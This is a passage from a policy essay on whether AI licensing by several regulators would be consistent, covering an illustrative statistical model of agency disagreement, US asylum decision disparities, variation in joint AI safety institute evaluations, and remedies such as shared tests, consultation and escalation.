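The cases with a shared test are not the ones with the most agreement, as the contrast between medicines and arms exports shows. This comparison is rough because only the medicines case has a rate of agreement. The arms and crypto cases attracted attention because they were controversial, and nobody has published how often European governments agree on routine arms exports.

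The evidence available to the authorities may matter more for consistency than the wording of the test. The two medicines agencies usually see much the same trials. The governments exporting arms had unequal information about the war and did not all treat the same facts as relevant.

None of the eight cases combines a shared test, a single decider and a public record of refusals, so none shows how consistent such a system would be. A numerical model and the records of other single-standard systems can partly fill this gap.

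### An illustrative model of disagreement

The numbers in this example do not describe any real agency. Two agencies each give every AI model a risk score and approve the model if its score is below a certain line. Both agencies' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same average and spread. The correlation between the two agencies' scores is 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always gave the same score, and a correlation of 0 would mean that neither score helped to predict the other.

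Suppose the strict agency approves models that score below the average, and the lenient one approves models that score up to one standard deviation above it. The strict agency approves 50% of models, the lenient one approves 84.1%, and both approve 49.4%. They disagree about 50 + 84.1 − (2 × 49.4), or roughly 35% of models. In nearly all of these cases, the lenient agency approves a model that the strict one refuses. The reverse happens with about 0.6% of models.

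If a new law makes both agencies draw the line at the average score, they will still disagree about roughly 20% of models, or arccos(0.8)/π. This formula comes from drawing each AI model as a point on a sheet of paper, with the points scattered evenly in all directions around the centre. Each agency has an arrow from the centre, and its score for a model is how far the point lies in the direction of that arrow. If the two agencies' scores have a correlation of 0.8, their arrows are about 37 degrees apart, because the cosine of that angle is 0.8. Each agency's line runs through the centre at a right angle to its arrow, so the two lines also cross at about 37 degrees. The agencies disagree about the points in the two narrow wedges between the lines, which together cover about 74 of the 360 degrees.

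The shared threshold removes about 15 of the 35 percentage points of disagreement. Only better shared measurement, which raises the correlation, can remove the rest.

| Correlation between scores | Disagreement with different lines | Disagreement with both lines at the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 35% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 34% | 5% |

Better measurement achieves almost nothing while the agencies draw their lines at different risk scores. Even if they gave every model identical scores, they would disagree about the 34% of models that fall between the two lines. Once the lines match, better measurement helps, but it takes a lot of work. If each score is the model's true risk plus a random error, and the two agencies' errors are independent, disagreement would fall from 20% to 11% if each agency averaged four independent tests instead of running one.

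How often the agencies agree also depends on where they draw the shared line. If both draw it one standard deviation above the average, each approves 84% of models and they disagree about only 12%. But each would still approve 38% of the models that the other refuses, so the low disagreement rate under this lenient line hides a good deal of inconsistency. The medicines agencies' high agreement rates may overstate their consistency in the same way.

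The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. It has a single scale of risk, so it cannot represent one agency assessing national security and another assessing consumer safety. Its agencies never learn from each other's decisions or face political pressure, and its companies cannot choose where to apply. Real AI risks also may not follow the bell curve it assumes, since a few AI systems could be far more dangerous than the rest.

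### Asylum decisions under one standard

US asylum cases show how much decisions can vary when everyone applies the same test. An applicant must have a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers over seven years and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years. The officers' cases came from 11 countries that produce many valid claims. Clerks assign cases randomly within each regional asylum office, so officers in the same office should grant asylum at similar rates.

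The researchers classed an officer as an outlier if the officer's grant rate was more than 50% above or below their office's average. In an office that granted 40% of claims, for example, outliers granted below 20% or above 60%. In the most consistent of the eight offices, 2% of officers were outliers, compared with 51% in the least consistent.

Part of that contrast arises because a low average makes it easier to count as an outlier, and the least consistent office granted only 26% of claims, while the most consistent granted 62%. But two other offices had similar averages, 35% and 38%, and outliers made up 6% of officers in one and 35% in the other. Chance cannot explain the least consistent office either, because the study included only officers with at least 50 decisions, and an officer with 50 decisions and an underlying grant rate of 26% would be an outlier by chance only about 4% of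 the time.

Differences in applicants' nationality do not explain the variation. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In the least consistent asylum office, grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68%, and one officer decided 273 Chinese cases without granting any.

Consistency also depended on the kind of case. In one office, 3 of 42 officers were outliers on Chinese claims, but 15 of 39 were outliers on Indian claims. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that the officers may have disagreed about how much persecution or fraud there was in Indian cases. An AI regulator could similarly apply its standards consistently to familiar chatbots but not to a new kind of agent.

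The researchers knew of no evidence that disagreements about the substance of asylum law caused the disparities. They thought it just as likely that officials differed in how readily they believed applicants, or in their politics and backgrounds. Female judges, for instance, granted asylum at a 44% higher rate than male judges did. The researchers therefore did not recommend a more detailed legal definition. They also rejected quotas, because an office's average might itself be wrong. They proposed better hiring and training, and suggested that judges with very high and very low grant rates hear some cases together to find out why they differ.

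Canada's refugee board had tried something similar in the late 1990s. When two regional offices' grant rates for claimants from the same country differed by more than 30 percentage points, the board checked whether its information on that country was up to date and encouraged decision-makers to discuss their differences. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law expert, accepted that the American disparities were dramatic but cautioned against drastic responses, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

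Disability benefits appeals have had the same problem as asylum cases. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite a 1972 study of 252 examiners who heard appeals against refusals of disability benefits. Nineteen overturned 66% to 80% of the refusals they heard, while 26 overturned 21% to 30%. Taylor, in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, treats the asylum findings as déjà vu.

AI licensing would probably be less erratic than asylum decisions, because an AI regulator would have technical staff and test reports, while an asylum officer often has to judge whether a stranger is telling the truth about events in another country. But the asylum officers decided many similar cases and could learn from experience, which AI regulators could not do to the same extent. The asylum decisions were erratic even though the officers all worked for one agency. Making a single authority responsible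 for AI models would prevent conflicts with other authorities, but its own officials could still treat similar models differently.

### How much AI evaluations vary

Government testers have sometimes obtained different results from the same AI model, even on simple tests. In late 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) reports that on school mathematics problems, the US team measured 96.4% accuracy, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

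A reading test produced a wider gap that was not due to a mistake. The model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The US team spent more time improving its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. If a law had set a pass mark of 80, only the US team would have passed the model. In a test of dangerous abilities, where a high score is bad, the most thorough team would be the most likely to refuse a licence. A shared standard would therefore need to specify how hard testers should try to bring out a model's abilities.

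*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise in which testers from eight countries and the European Commission checked whether AI agents, which can use tools to carry out tasks, would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The testers also compared human graders with two AI graders across nine languages. In judging whether an agent had behaved safely, one AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

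The human graders sometimes disagreed with each other as well, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name. This is a dispute about what counts as harm, so more computing power or cleaner code cannot settle it. Regulators would have to agree on the answer before testing began.

In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the choice of benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) affected success rates more than anything else. Removing one of an agent's tools or changing its instructions made no significant difference. A setting that controls randomness affected one of the two models. These results qualify the earlier finding that small differences in method can have large effects. Regulators with limited time should probably agree on the tasks first.

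If one benchmark is harder than another, regulators could compensate by lowering its pass mark. This would not work if the two benchmarks ranked the same models in different orders, which *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found can happen. One authority might then approve model A and refuse model B while another did the opposite, both using respectable tests. A law that required a model to be "safe" without naming a benchmark would allow both decisions.

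The institutes ran these joint exercises to study methods, which they sometimes varied on purpose, so the results do not measure how often regulators would disagree about a licence. The models they tested are also now old. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found only three published exercises by the international network of institutes. The latest was from July 2025, and the United States did not take part in it.

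More recent reviews suggest that the underlying problem remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systematic evaluations of agents' reliability as limited and not standardised. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, partly because the technology changes quickly. A legislature could write common measurements into law now, but it would need a way to replace them.

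### What each remedy can fix

Authorities can reach conflicting decisions because they ask different questions, apply different thresholds or judge the same facts differently. No single remedy deals with all three causes and also keeps an authority's own officials consistent.

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A shared test | Different questions, and different thresholds if it sets a number | Different judgements of the same facts |
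| Common measurements | Different judgements of the same facts | Different questions and thresholds |
| One lead authority | All three causes of conflict between authorities | Variation between its own officials |
| A duty to consult | Judgements that rest on incomplete information | Disagreements that survive discussion |
| Escalation to a higher body | Any conflict, once someone raises it | Delay, and mistakes by the higher body |
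| One court | Different readings of the law | Different judgements of fact, where judges defer to officials |

Governments have plenty of experience with these remedies because shared authority is common. The average US law delegates powers to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue that coordination usually works better than trying to merge the agencies. They consider the problem worst when every agency must agree, because any one of them can then block the project.

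Freeman and Rossi's best example of common measurement is a joint rule on cars by the US environmental and road safety agencies, which regulate vehicle emissions and fuel economy under separate statutes. The agencies pooled their data and formed joint technical teams, and the road safety agency updated its cost model with the environmental agency's research. Each kept its own model, so they could still check each other's work. AI regulators could similarly share test results and records of how an agent behaved, then analyse them separately.

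Duties to consult range from a courtesy to a veto. The US environmental agency "may consult" other agencies about a pesticide but does not have to. The energy regulator must follow other agencies' recommendations on hydropower licences unless they conflict with its legal duties, and must publish its reasons for rejecting one. Freeman and Rossi think consultation is most useful when agencies have different missions and each knows something the others do not. The duty to consult in the European arms rules is closer to a courtesy.

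Consultation also has a political drawback. Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that when Congress orders agencies to coordinate, it may become less clear who in the executive is accountable. If three agencies had all commented on an AI model that later caused a disaster, each could blame the others.

Merging agencies, or giving one of them the lead, can move a dispute inside one organisation without resolving it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress combined functions from more than 40 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Freeman and Rossi report that disputes over responsibility for drug trafficking cases continued afterwards. A merged agency can settle such disputes more easily because everyone has the same boss, but outsiders may find it harder to notice them.

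Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a single US agency to review frontier models. It would have 30 days to examine a model before release and 72 hours to assess an urgent threat, after which it could impose temporary measures. Rasser stresses that Congress must create both a credible evaluator and a legal power to act on its findings. In June the government restricted Anthropic's models without publishing any evaluation.

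Escalation suits disputes that consultation cannot resolve. Freeman and Rossi cite the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress set up after the 2008 financial crisis partly to arbitrate between financial regulators. The European Commission has a similar role in disputed bans under the AI Act, but an authority's failure to act cannot trigger that procedure.

Sending every case to one court would prevent splits like the one over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Such splits can be large. In the asylum study, one federal appeals court was more than 12 times as likely as another to rule for applicants from the same group of countries. A single court could still issue different rulings if two statutes required different things.

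The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey has proposed a more active role for judges. Public Citizen's *Sharkey on Agency Coordination in Consumer Protection* explains that a court reviewing one agency's interpretation of the law would ask other agencies with related powers for their views. In an AI case, a judge could learn that the Commerce Department's testers disagreed with the officials who had restricted a model. Consulting other agencies would take time, so it would suit a final ruling better than an emergency one.

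### Whether several deciders are better than one

Regulators can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, China's standard for generative AI doesn't require testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, and every provincial office that works from the standard has the same gap.

Several authorities can catch each other's mistakes. If the European Medicines Agency's doubts about the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab were right, it caught one, and the Chinese police did the same when they inspected AI services that had already completed a filing. Freeman and Rossi describe this as insurance against any one agency's failure. They add that agencies may compete to produce better information, and that a company has to spend more to influence several regulators than one.

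The illustrative model can quantify this insurance. Suppose half of all AI models are dangerous, meaning their true risk is above average, and both agencies set their thresholds at the average. Each score is again the true risk plus an independent error.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models that get approval | Safe models that do not |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides alone | 15% | 15% |
| Both agencies must approve | 5% | 25% |
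| Approval from either agency is enough | 25% | 5% |
| The agencies average their scores and decide once | 11% | 11% |

A second veto stops two-thirds of the dangerous models that one agency would have let through, but it also blocks many more safe ones, so the total number of mistakes stays the same. Whether the second veto is worthwhile depends on which mistake does more harm. For a model that might help kill thousands of people, a legislature could reasonably accept many mistaken refusals to avoid one mistaken approval. A second veto would be harder to justify for a hiring tool that companies can correct after release.

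The third arrangement resembles the EU's crypto rules, under which approval from any one country lets a firm operate across the EU. Adding authorities to such a system makes mistaken approvals more likely, whereas independent judgement by several regulators protects the public when any one of them can refuse a product. Supporters of multiple regulators therefore need to specify whether each one could refuse a product or admit it to the whole market.

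Vetoes also do more harm than the model implies. A company may have to satisfy several agencies one after another, and each can delay a product without formally refusing it. Freeman and Rossi accept that overlapping powers can make regulators harder to capture, but note that where each agency has a veto, an interest group needs to capture only one to block everything. A developer with influence over a single agency could use that influence to keep a competitor's AI model off the market.

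Companies can also use one regulator against another. Freeman and Rossi cite accounts of the 2008 crisis in which large banks appealed to sympathetic officials at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to counter a more aggressive regulator. Officials can similarly draw on more than one statute, as the Pentagon did when it excluded Anthropic under two laws and needed only one to hold up in court.

Rasser argues that the current system is already captured, because one company's untested claims about another's product can lead to a shutdown. Critics fear that industry or politicians would control a single AI agency, but fixed terms for its leaders, protected funding and compulsory written findings would make it harder to influence. These protections would work better against quiet pressure than against a president or a congressional majority determined to change the agency's decisions. In that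 case, a second authority might be the only one still willing to act.

The last arrangement in the table partly avoids this dilemma. Two teams test a model separately, combine their results, and leave one authority to make the decision. This produces fewer mistakes overall than a single agency or two vetoes, and the developer gets one answer. But it works only if the teams make different mistakes. If a law required both teams to use the same benchmark, and that benchmark missed a dangerous ability, averaging their scores would not reveal it. Each team would need to choose some of its own tests, even though their results would then agree less often.
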